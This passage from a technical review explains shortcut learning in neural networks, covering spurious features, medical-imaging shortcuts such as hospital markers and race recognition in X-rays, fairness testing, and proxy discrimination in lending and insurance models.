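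This last argument fails if the exceptions are a fixed share of the data. The spurious weight stops growing when γ reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 2.2 if 10% of examples are exceptions, and the XOR weights may then catch up. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse an idealised network with a single hidden unit, in which the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ). The rate is 0.44 with 20% exceptions, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%. Recovery is therefore about 32 times slower with 0.1% exceptions than with 20%.

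Their simulations are consistent with this account. With 100 inputs and enough exceptions, several hidden units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly. Other units continued to encode the spurious input, so the network retained the shortcut even after learning the right rule. There is still no full proof for a fixed share of exceptions.

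### Memorising the exceptions

The linear model in the worked example recovered because it could fit the exceptions only by using the core feature. An *overparameterised* network has more than enough weights to fit every training example, so it can memorise the exceptions instead.

A small change to the example shows why memorising can be the preferred solution. Suppose there are 100 training examples, ten of them exceptions, and each example has a private input that equals 10 for that example and zero for all others. Gradient descent still approaches the max-margin rule, which is the rule with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. A rule based on the core feature needs a weight of 1, so its sum is 1. A rule based on the spurious feature needs a weight of ⅓, which adds 0.11 to the sum and leaves the exceptions with a margin of −1. Correcting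 each exception takes a private weight of 0.2, which adds 0.04, or 0.4 for all ten. The total is about 0.51, so using the spurious feature and memorising the exceptions gives a smaller sum than using the core feature. The rule with the smallest sum of all is a mixture, in which the spurious feature still contributes about 1.7 times as much to the score as the core feature. This mixture classifies all the training data correctly but gets every new exception wrong.

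In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in images. They gave more weight to examples from small groups, so that each group counted equally in training, and then varied the size of the model:

| Task | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, models that fit all the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour (celebrity photographs) | 25.6% | over 60% |
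| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average error fell as the models grew. When training gave extra weight to small groups, the small models could not memorise the exceptions in those groups, so they had to learn features that worked for every group. The large models fitted every exception in training and then failed on new ones. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so a small model trained in the ordinary way is no safer.

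In experiments on artificial data, larger models did worse on the exceptions only if the ordinary examples were a large enough majority and the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the core one. When the groups were equally large, more parameters improved accuracy on the worst group. The paper also proves that, with at least 2,000 ordinary examples for every exception and a spurious feature with little noise, a sufficiently overparameterised linear model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. A model without the extra inputs can keep that error below a quarter. The theorem assumes an extreme imbalance, but larger models also did worse on the exceptions in the image experiments, where exceptions were far more common.

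In the artificial data, the spurious feature was less noisy than the core feature but no simpler. A model that used the noisier core feature would have had to memorise more examples. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* likewise notes that models sometimes learn spurious correlations that are not inherently easier. If the core feature is noisy, using the spurious one can be the right choice for data like the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss on such data, so removing the shortcut may worsen an ordinary test score.

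### When the easy feature is a protected trait

None of these mechanisms depends on what a feature means, so a protected trait can be the easy feature. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with training sets in which several features predicted the label equally well. In one set of drawings, for example, every object in a class had the same colour, shape, size and orientation, and each of these differed between classes. The researchers then showed the trained network objects that mixed these features, such as the colour of one class with the shape of another, to see which feature decided the answer.

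Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network, each ten times with different starting weights. All three relied far more on colour than on the other features. The features ranked in much the same order for each kind of network, which suggests that the order depends more on the features than on the network's design. To explain the order, the researchers estimated each feature's complexity by finding the smallest network that could learn it almost perfectly. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while orientation needed more than 273,000.

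Their explanation rests on earlier work showing that random weights are much more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one. The probability that random weights produce a given function is at most about 2^(−aK + b), where K is the length of the function's shortest description and a and b are constants. Training would then find simple solutions because there are so many of them. In line with this, networks that started near a solution based on shape, size or orientation often drifted towards colour when the researchers changed their weights and retrained them. Networks that started near a colour solution stayed with colour even after large changes to their weights.

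The researchers repeated the test with UTKFace, a collection of more than 33,000 face photographs labelled by age, sex and ethnicity. They built training sets in which these traits predicted the label equally well. All three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, then on sex, and least on age. When ethnicity no longer predicted the label, they relied most on sex. The preference was weaker than the one for colour in the drawings. The three traits together did not fully explain the networks' accuracy, so the networks had probably also learned to use a cue that nobody had labelled.

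Scimeca and colleagues conclude that networks favour skin colour. This is plausible, since the networks favoured colour in the drawings, but the experiment does not separate skin colour from other visible differences between the ethnic groups in the data. They also did not measure the complexity of the three traits in faces. The result is still worrying for anyone who trains a model on photographs of people, because if a biased sample makes ethnicity and a legitimate feature equally predictive, the network may not use them equally.

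Training on equal numbers of examples from each group may not prevent unequal accuracy. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the preference for simple patterns can harm a group whose examples are harder for the model to learn, even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut.

### Do scale and pretraining help?

A larger network has more capacity to learn the core feature, but the experiments above give little reason to expect that it will. The networks of Shah and colleagues had ample capacity for the complex features but did not use them. In the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, adding depth increased the bias. More data of the same kind does not reliably fix the problem either. In one version of the XOR theorem, the network is trained on far more examples than it would need to learn XOR alone, and it still learns only the shortcut.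 Additional examples help more if the shortcut fails on them.

The training method may also affect which feature a network learns. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that gradient descent on the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while SGD with small batches favours core features. In their experiment with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the bias, and adding noise to the images increased it. This need not contradict the XOR theorem, which applies to SGD with very large batches. Li, Gai and Zhang's proof assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut, so it doesn't explain how a network that has learned only the shortcut would acquire the core feature.

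The background can still influence a pretrained network, even though the bird should be more available to one that has already learned to recognise birds from millions of other images. Hermann and colleagues found this influence in networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and Zaazou and Thomas found it in the more recent SigLIP 2 when they fine-tuned it on Waterbirds. Zaazou and Thomas's training method largely fixed the problem, so the model could represent the birds well enough, but ordinary fine-tuning still gave too much weight to the background.

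There is less evidence about the largest language models. Li and colleagues state that scaling up has not solved the problem and cite a 2024 study of shortcuts in language models, but their own experiment used coloured digits. Unlike the networks in this section, a language model that answers from a prompt may never have trained on a dataset for the task. Any shortcut it uses would then have to come from its earlier training or from the prompt.

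## Unequal errors from shortcuts in medical imaging

When a model relies on an easy feature, its errors fall mainly on people for whom that feature predicts the wrong answer. If the feature is a protected trait or correlates with one, those people are concentrated in particular groups. Researchers have studied this most closely in medical imaging, where a network may detect the hospital or the patient's age as well as the disease.

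### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 patients, half of them sick. Group A contains 90% of the sick patients, and group B contains 90% of the healthy ones:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 450 | 50 |
| Healthy | 50 | 450 |

A model that uses only group membership will call everyone in A sick and everyone in B healthy. It is right about 900 patients, or 90%, but it misses all 50 sick patients in B and wrongly calls all 50 healthy patients in A sick. Accuracy is 90% in each group, so comparing accuracy between groups would not reveal the problem. Researchers therefore compare the *false-negative rate*, which is the share of sick patients whom the model calls healthy, and the *false-positive rate*, which is the share of healthy patients whom it calls sick. The false-negative rate is 0% in A and 100% in B, while the false-positive rate is 100% in A and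 0% in B.

Real models also use signs of disease, but group membership can still change the diagnosis. Suppose the odds of being sick in the training data are 9 to 1 in group A and 1 to 9 in group B, and an image shows a sign that is five times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. A model that combines the evidence correctly multiplies the odds by five. For a patient in B this gives odds of 5 to 9, a 36% chance of disease, so a model with a 50% cutoff calls the patient healthy. The same image from a patient in A gives odds of 45 to 1. These are the best possible predictions for patients who resemble the training data. At a hospital where the disease is equally common in both groups, the model would miss sick patients in B because it would still lower their odds based on group membership, which doesn't predict disease there.

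### Models that recognise the hospital

The earlier example of a classifier that identified hospitals from a metal token comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana.

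The researchers trained a network on combined X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. They measured its performance by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
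| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana (not used in training) | 0.815 |

The network scored higher on the combined test than at either hospital alone because ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients raises the combined score. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861. The network did about as well in Indiana as within Mount Sinai, so the drop from 0.931 mostly reflects the loss of a nonmedical cue, the patient's hospital.

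A second network, trained to identify the hospital, misclassified only 12 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Covering the token would not have prevented this. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

To test whether differences in prevalence caused the shortcut, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided:

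| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better in the ordinary test and worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, but the pattern holds whichever hospital has more cases.

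A model trained at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. One network identified without error whether images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%).

Early COVID-19 classifiers had an even easier shortcut, because their developers often took all the positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources then matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on one such dataset, which combined 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They estimated that the networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays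 from Spanish hospitals. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, also did well on images from their own dataset and poorly on images from elsewhere.

The researchers then edited images to find the cause. X-rays usually carry a letter marking the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image raised the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about a million for the negative image and cut them by a factor of almost 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had so large an effect. These figures come from a single pair of images, but they show that a marker with no medical meaning could outweigh everything else in the picture.

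Developers can avoid some of these cues by choosing image sources more carefully. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest* (2023) reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection from computer scientists. The same check found no such cues in three collections curated by medical professionals.

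Testing at a new hospital would expose the marker, but not every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If more men than women tested positive everywhere, a classifier that used sex would keep much of its accuracy. Zech and colleagues give a similar warning about pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network that relies on the tube may do well at many hospitals but be useless in an emergency department, where patients have not yet had treatment.

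### Recognising race in an X-ray

A medical image can contain information about the patient's race, a protected trait, as well as about the hospital and scanner. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe they cannot do from an X-ray. The networks' AUC was 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospital systems not used in training, 0.81 on mammograms, and 0.87 to 0.90 on chest CT scans from outside collections.

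Body type, diagnosis, age and sex explain little of the networks' ability to recognise race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached 0.61 at most. Age, sex, diagnosis and body type together reached about 0.65. The information about race was spread throughout the image, so networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. They could still recognise race after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that radiologists could no longer tell they were X-rays.

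These results make it unlikely that a developer could prevent a model from recognising race by cropping or blurring images. They do not establish that diagnostic models treat patients differently because of race. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that this happens, because earlier studies found unequal performance, but they state that their own work did not establish any new disparity.

### Encoding a trait and using it

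A network *encodes* a trait if someone can recover the trait from its internal features, the numbers it calculates from an image before giving its answer. It *uses* the trait only if its answer depends on that information. This distinction matches the one between proxy capacity and proxy use.

The usual test of whether a diagnostic network encodes a trait such as race is to freeze the network, replace its last layer and train the new layer to predict the trait. The new layer may succeed even if the original one did not use the trait. Suppose a network calculates two independent, normally distributed features, u and v, with equal variance. Its disease score is u + v, while a patient's race depends only on u − v. A new layer could recover race perfectly, but the disease score would contain no information about race, because the sum of two such features is independent of their difference.

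Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) showed in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that the test can be misleading. They applied it to CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford. The new layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78 when it used features from a network trained to detect disease, and with the same AUC when it used features from a network trained only on everyday photographs. The second network had not been trained on any X-rays, so it could not have learned to detect race in them. Even features from a network with random weights gave an AUC of 0.67. Much of the information about race therefore remains after almost any processing of the image, whether or not a diagnosis depends on it.

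### Shortcut testing

To find out whether a trait causes unequal errors, researchers have to change how strongly a network encodes it and see how the errors change. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) developed a procedure for this in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*. Their main example is age and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Age is a hard case because it affects the risk of many diseases, so a good model may legitimately use it.

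1. They train a network with two outputs, one for effusion and one for age, which share the same internal features.
2. They scale the influence of the age output on the shared features. A positive factor makes the features encode age more strongly, and a negative factor makes them encode it less. With 25 factors and five random seeds, this gives 125 networks.
3. They measure encoding by freezing the features and training a new layer to predict age. Always guessing the average age gives an error of 13.6 years, while a network trained only to predict age has an error of 6.4. A smaller error means stronger encoding.
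4. They measure unfairness by how steeply two rates change with age: the share of effusions that the network detects, and the share of patients without effusion for whom it raises a false alarm.
5. They calculate the rank correlation between the age error and unfairness across the networks, leaving out any with an AUC below 0.8.

A negative correlation indicates a shortcut, because networks with stronger encoding are less fair. To check that the procedure worked, the researchers also strengthened and weakened the link between age and effusion. They built a biased dataset mainly by dropping older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, and a balanced one by matching the ages of patients with and without effusion.

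| Dataset | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | AUC of the standard network | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.883 | 0.116 (not significant) |
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 |

The standard network scored best on the biased data because age now predicted the diagnosis better, but it was also much less fair. Reducing how strongly the network encoded age roughly halved the unfairness on that data and slightly lowered performance.

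The comparison also confirms that how well a network encodes age does not reliably show how much its performance depends on age. Brown and colleagues selected networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, from those trained on the two altered datasets. Performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for networks trained on the balanced data, and by 47% for those trained on the biased data.

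They then applied the procedure to race, using networks that detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert images. They measured encoding by how well a new layer could tell Black from White patients, so a positive correlation indicates a shortcut. The correlation was 0.469. Some of the altered networks were fairer than the standard one and just as accurate, which suggests that relying on race did not make the standard network more accurate.

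Unequal performance can also have other causes. In a study of a skin-disease classifier, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the network encoded age strongly and detected acne less often in older patients. Yet the correlation between age error and unfairness was −0.177 and not statistically significant. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause, and suggest that acne may look different in older people or that the labels may be less reliable. This conclusion seems a little strong, because the correlation is not much weaker than the −0.224 that they treat as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-rays. Their procedure can detect that unfairness depends on how strongly the network encodes an attribute such as age, but it does not measure how much of the unfairness a shortcut explains.

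### Corrections that fail at new hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same link on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the demographic trait, the training method and its settings. They measured unfairness by comparing how often the networks missed disease in different groups. The largest gaps, of up to 30 percentage points, were between age groups.

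Networks that encoded a trait more strongly had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in identifying X-rays with no sign of disease, 0.71 for race in detecting effusion, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. Brown and colleagues changed the encoding directly, but Yang and colleagues mostly compared networks that differed in several ways, so some other difference could have affected both encoding and fairness. In both studies, stronger encoding tended to accompany less equal errors within a single dataset.

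Methods that give more weight to badly served groups, or that remove demographic information from a network's features, worked well in Boston. When detecting an enlarged heart, standard networks had a gap of about 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The corrected networks could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. But for X-rays with no sign of disease, the reliability of predicted probabilities differed more between groups in fairer networks.

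The researchers then tested the networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. A network with a high AUC in Boston usually had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and trait, the fairer a network was in Boston, the less fair it was elsewhere. In another three, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

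A network can become less fair at a new hospital because its error rate can rise more for one group than for another. One network, trained at Stanford to identify X-rays with no sign of disease, missed disease about equally often in women and men there. In Boston, its rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

A developer who has data from only one hospital therefore can't just pick the network with the smallest gap there. Yang and colleagues found that picking the network that encoded the trait least led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average across 42 combinations of collection, diagnosis and trait. A likely reason is that when a network relies on a trait, its errors may happen to balance across groups at one hospital but not at another with different patients. *Drop the shortcuts*, by Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), similarly reports that training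 on altered copies of the images made race harder to detect in the network's encoding and improved fairness.

### Do the gaps come from the models or the data?

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that chest X-ray classifiers were more likely to label sick patients as healthy if the patients belonged to historically under-served groups. Much of the concern about unequal diagnosis goes back to their paper, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*.

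Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, objected that the data could have produced these gaps in several ways. The groups differed in age and in how common each disease was. In CheXpert, for example, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had an X-ray with no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. With differences this large, a single cutoff for the whole population should be expected to give unequal error rates. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also raised confounding in a second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

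Prevalence does not by itself change the rate of missed disease, because that rate is calculated only among sick patients. It affects the rate if the model can tell which group a patient belongs to and adjusts its score, as in the worked example. In that case, the objection about prevalence and the shortcut explanation describe the same process. The rate can also differ because the sick patients differ between groups, for instance if young people tend to have diseases that are harder to see, and then the model may not be using the group at all.

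Bernhardt and colleagues also object that the labels may be wrong. Suppose a group contains 100 sick patients and doctors have wrongly recorded 20 of them as healthy. A test using the doctors' labels would count 20 false alarms against a model that correctly classified all 100 as sick, and would give a perfect score to a model that repeated the doctors' mistakes. This makes the test unreliable, but it does not explain the gaps that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. Such label errors make a perfect model appear to raise too many alarms, whereas their classifiers appeared to raise too few. If doctors had missed disease more often in under-served groups, the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

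Glocker and colleagues, whose team included all three writers of the first letter, later tested the objection about the patient mix. They resampled the test data so that the racial groups were equal in size, with similar ages and the same rates of disease. The cutoff gave a false-positive rate of 20% across all patients. For the "no finding" task, a false positive is a sick patient whom the network classifies as healthy.

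| Measure | Group | CheXpert, original | CheXpert, resampled | MIMIC-CXR, original | MIMIC-CXR, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients called healthy | Black | 23% | 20% | 25% | 21% |
| Sick patients called healthy | White | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Effusions detected | Black | 71% | 72% | 79% | 80% |
| Effusions detected | White | 77% | 78% | 84% | 85% |

Most of the gap in missed disease disappeared, so the objection was largely right on this point, but the gap in detecting effusion remained. On CheXpert, the AUC for effusion after resampling was also slightly lower for Black patients (0.85) than for White patients (0.87), so changing the cutoff would not fully solve the problem. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but they did find some association between race and the effusion score in their statistical tests.

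In each of their shortcut-testing comparisons, Brown and colleagues tested all the networks on the same patients with the same labels, so the mix of patients cannot explain why networks that encoded age more strongly were less fair.

A patient whose disease goes undetected suffers the same harm whatever the cause, but what a developer should do depends on the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that resampling, reweighting or new cutoffs can correct for differences in age and prevalence. If doctors have systematically mislabelled one group's images, the most effective and perhaps only remedy is to relabel them.

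### Newer models and continuous predictions

Newer *vision-language* models, which learn from images paired with text rather than from labelled images alone, also make unequal errors. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examines one such model on MIMIC-CXR. Its rate of missed disease differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms. A single cutoff would produce this pattern if scores were systematically higher in some groups than in others, so the pattern doesn't show whether the model relied on a shortcut or the groups had different diseases.

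Methods for telling these causes apart have improved since 2018, but many developers do not collect the evidence these methods require. According to *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis* (2026), a review of models that combine images with other patient data, models trained at one centre still often exploit scanner type, patient demographics or annotation style. Most studies in the field report only overall performance.

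DeGrave and colleagues suggested that COVID-19 models should predict a number, such as the severity of the visible disease, rather than a yes-or-no diagnosis, because this would be more useful to doctors. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Shortcut to Nowhere* that predicting a number does not remove the risk of shortcuts. They trained networks on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds to predict either the digit or the angle of a rotated "2". Each colour usually accompanied a particular range of digits or angles.

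The networks tended to fail outright on colour-digit combinations that were rare in training when naming the digit, but when they predicted the angle, the error grew gradually with distance from the colour's usual range. Having few training examples did not always lead to a large error, so counting the patients in each group would not reliably show who was at risk of large errors.

One of Xu and colleagues' benchmarks predicts age from photographs of faces, with race as the spurious feature, but they did not study medical images. If the pattern carries over to medicine, a model that predicts disease severity could be accurate for typical members of every group and badly wrong for unusual ones. Suppose most patients from one group had mild disease in the training data. The model might slightly underestimate a moderate case from that group and greatly underestimate a severe one. The group's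 average error would hide this, because most of its members would have mild disease. To detect it, an evaluator would have to compare patients from different groups at the same level of severity.

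## How a model rebuilds a protected trait it was not given

Neural networks can recover a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and simpler models can often recover race or sex from an ordinary table of personal details. Deleting the trait from such a table therefore doesn't remove its influence. If the trait helps predict the label, training gives extra weight to inputs associated with the trait. The better the remaining inputs predict the trait, the more of its effect returns, and in a large dataset nearly all of it can return.

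Computer scientists call deleting a protected trait from the data *fairness through unawareness*. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes this approach as ineffective because other features encode the same trait. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023) reports an experiment in which classifiers could predict gender and race from the remaining columns, and removing the two traits did not make decisions more equal.

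### Omitted-variable bias

Suppose an outcome y depends on an input x and on a trait s, which is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else:

y = a + b·x + g·s + noise

Here g is the difference between the groups among people with the same x. Now a developer deletes s. If s is correlated with x, the best straight-line prediction of s from x has some slope d:

s = c + d·x + error

Substituting this into the first equation gives

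y = (a + g·c) + (b + g·d)·x + noise

A linear model trained without s will therefore give x a weight of b + g·d instead of b. The extra g·d, which statisticians call *omitted-variable bias*, is the part of the trait's effect that the model captures through x.

Suppose a lender rates past borrowers from 0 to 100 on how reliably they repaid. The borrowers belong to two equally large groups, and the average rating is 70 in group A and 60 in group B. The lender deletes the group from the data and keeps only whether each person lives in a particular neighbourhood, which is true for 20% of group A and 80% of group B. Within each group, residents and non-residents repay equally well, so living there has no effect of its own.

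Four in five people with the flag belong to group B, so their average rating is 62. The average for people without it is 68. The model subtracts 6 points for the flag:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Prediction for someone without the flag | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| Prediction for someone with the flag | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| Average prediction | 66.8 | 63.2 | 3.6 |

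Deleting the group has reduced the gap from 10 points to 3.6. It has also created a new kind of error, because members of group A who live in the neighbourhood now get lower scores than equally good borrowers from group A who live elsewhere. If the developer put the group back into the data, the flag's weight would fall to zero.

The model reproduces 36% of the gap, and 36% is also the R² of predicting the group from the flag, meaning the share of the variation in group membership that the flag accounts for. This is not a coincidence. A linear model without s in effect replaces s with its best guess at s. In the example, the guess is an 80% chance of belonging to group B for people with the flag and 20% for people without it. That averages 68% among actual members of B and 32% among members of A, a difference of 36 points. The same rule holds for any number of inputs:

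reproduced gap = g × R²

where R² measures how well all the model's inputs together predict the trait. Any other differences between the groups, such as a difference in x itself, add to this gap.

### Many weak proxies

More flags give a better guess. If there are k flags like the first one, and they are independent of each other within each group, then

R² = 0.5625k / (1 + 0.5625k)

The constant is the squared difference between the groups' rates (0.6²) divided by four times a flag's variance within a group (4 × 0.16).

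| Number of flags | Points reproduced by a linear model | Points reproduced by the best possible model without the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 9.2 | 10.0 |

The best possible model does better than the linear one because the chance that someone belongs to group B rises with the number of flags along an S-shaped curve, not a straight line. Real columns usually overlap more than these flags do. Twenty copies of the same flag would still reproduce only 3.6 points.

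Many weak flags can together reproduce most of the gap. If each flag is true for 60% of group B and 40% of group A, one flag reproduces 0.4 of the 10 points and a compliance officer would probably consider it harmless, but 100 of them reproduce 8.1. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes *simple* proxies, single features linked to a trait, from *complex* ones, sets of features linked to it together. It also reports that institutions often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. A list made by rating one variable at a time can miss all 100 weak flags. Deleting the obvious proxies may not help much either. With 20 of the stronger flags, removing ten lowers the reproduced gap only from 9.2 points to 8.5.

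Something similar seems to happen in car insurance. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, analysed premiums quoted by 34 insurers in Illinois. They compared a rating variable's coefficient in regressions with and without the protected trait, the same comparison as putting the group back into the lender's data. The coefficient changed by a statistically significant amount for all 34 insurers, and for 16 the change also exceeded the researchers' size threshold. Premiums in zip codes with mainly minority residents were $34 to $158 a year higher than in white zip codes of comparable risk. The data describe zip codes instead of individual drivers and the protected trait was itself estimated, so Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of their method, not as a verdict on any insurer.

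### Is proxy discrimination inevitable?

The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that proxy discrimination is "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids the use of a trait that predicts the outcome and no permitted data captures the trait's predictive power more directly. They reserve the term for cases in which a feature is useful at least partly because of its link to the trait. In one of their examples, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for access to genetic testing for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because it indicates a family history of cancer, and it would probably stop predicting them if the model had the applicants' genetic results.

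The formula supports the core of this argument. If g is not zero and the other inputs carry any information about the trait, the best predictor without the trait will use them in its place. This happens whether or not anyone intends it, and banning the obvious proxies only shifts the weight to less obvious ones. But the argument covers only whether proxy discrimination occurs, and the formula shows that the amount can be small. A lender with a single 60/40 flag would meet Prince and Schwarcz's condition but reproduce only 4% of the gap.

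The condition about permitted data does most of the work. Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three reasons why a trait might predict an outcome:

| Type | Why the trait predicts the outcome | Example | What would end the proxy discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | It causes the outcome | The gene for Huntington's disease | No additional data |
| Opaque | It stands in for a cause that nobody can currently measure well | Sex as a sign of careful driving | A direct measure, such as a device that records sudden stops |
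| Indirect | It stands in for a measurable cause that is missing from the data | Sex as a sign of height, in a job that requires tall people | Recording height |

They apply "virtually inevitable" only to the causal and opaque types. Many traits belong to all three types. Sex predicts life expectancy partly through hormones, partly through social factors that are hard to quantify, and partly through habits such as smoking. An insurer that recorded smoking would reduce g but not eliminate it.

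The thesis fails when the data contain a direct measure of the real cause. Suppose the lender's two groups differ only because members of group B have less in savings. Once the model has accurate figures for savings, g is zero, so the flag has nothing to take over, even if it reveals the group perfectly. However, the gap in average predictions rises from 3.6 points to the full 10, because savings differ between the groups. The treatment of individuals improves, since a resident with large savings no longer loses 6 points for living in the neighbourhood. Ending proxy discrimination in Prince and Schwarcz's sense can therefore make group outcomes less equal.

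An inaccurate measure only partly ends it. If 80% of the variation in recorded savings within each group is real and the rest is random error, the best prediction for an individual lies 80% of the way from the group's average to the figure suggested by the record. The group's average still has 20% of the weight in that prediction, so g is 2 points instead of zero.

This makes it hard to predict the effect of larger datasets. Every new column can raise R², but a column that measures a real cause also lowers g. Prince and Schwarcz accept that the indirect type may become rarer as data improve, but they expect the problem to grow where a trait is directly predictive, as genetic results and existing illnesses are in health insurance. Their argument is strong in those cases. It is weaker for lending, where lenders could record more about applicants' finances, although they are unlikely to measure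 every relevant difference between groups.

### Excluding race from mortgage data

Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, tried deleting race from a simulated lender's data, which they based on 1990 mortgage applications from the Boston area. The records include whether the lender approved each loan but not whether the borrower defaulted, so the researchers simulated defaults using the approvals and realistic overall default rates. They trained models on 2,000 applicants with about 50 variables each and tested them on another 2,000.

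A random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) predicted different default rates for White, Black and Hispanic applicants when race was among its inputs. Removing race left most of the difference in place. Also removing the ten variables most strongly correlated with race reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

Gillis and Spiess assumed in their simulation that race had no direct effect on default, so g was zero and the experiment can't show that the model rebuilt race from the other 40 variables. The predictions differed because the groups differed in other attributes that affected default, as they would if the lender recorded savings. The experiment does show that banning race as an input may do little to equalise prices, but it doesn't measure how much real lenders' models use other variables as a substitute for race. The simulated defaults also depend on real approval decisions,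 so any bias in those decisions may have influenced the defaults.

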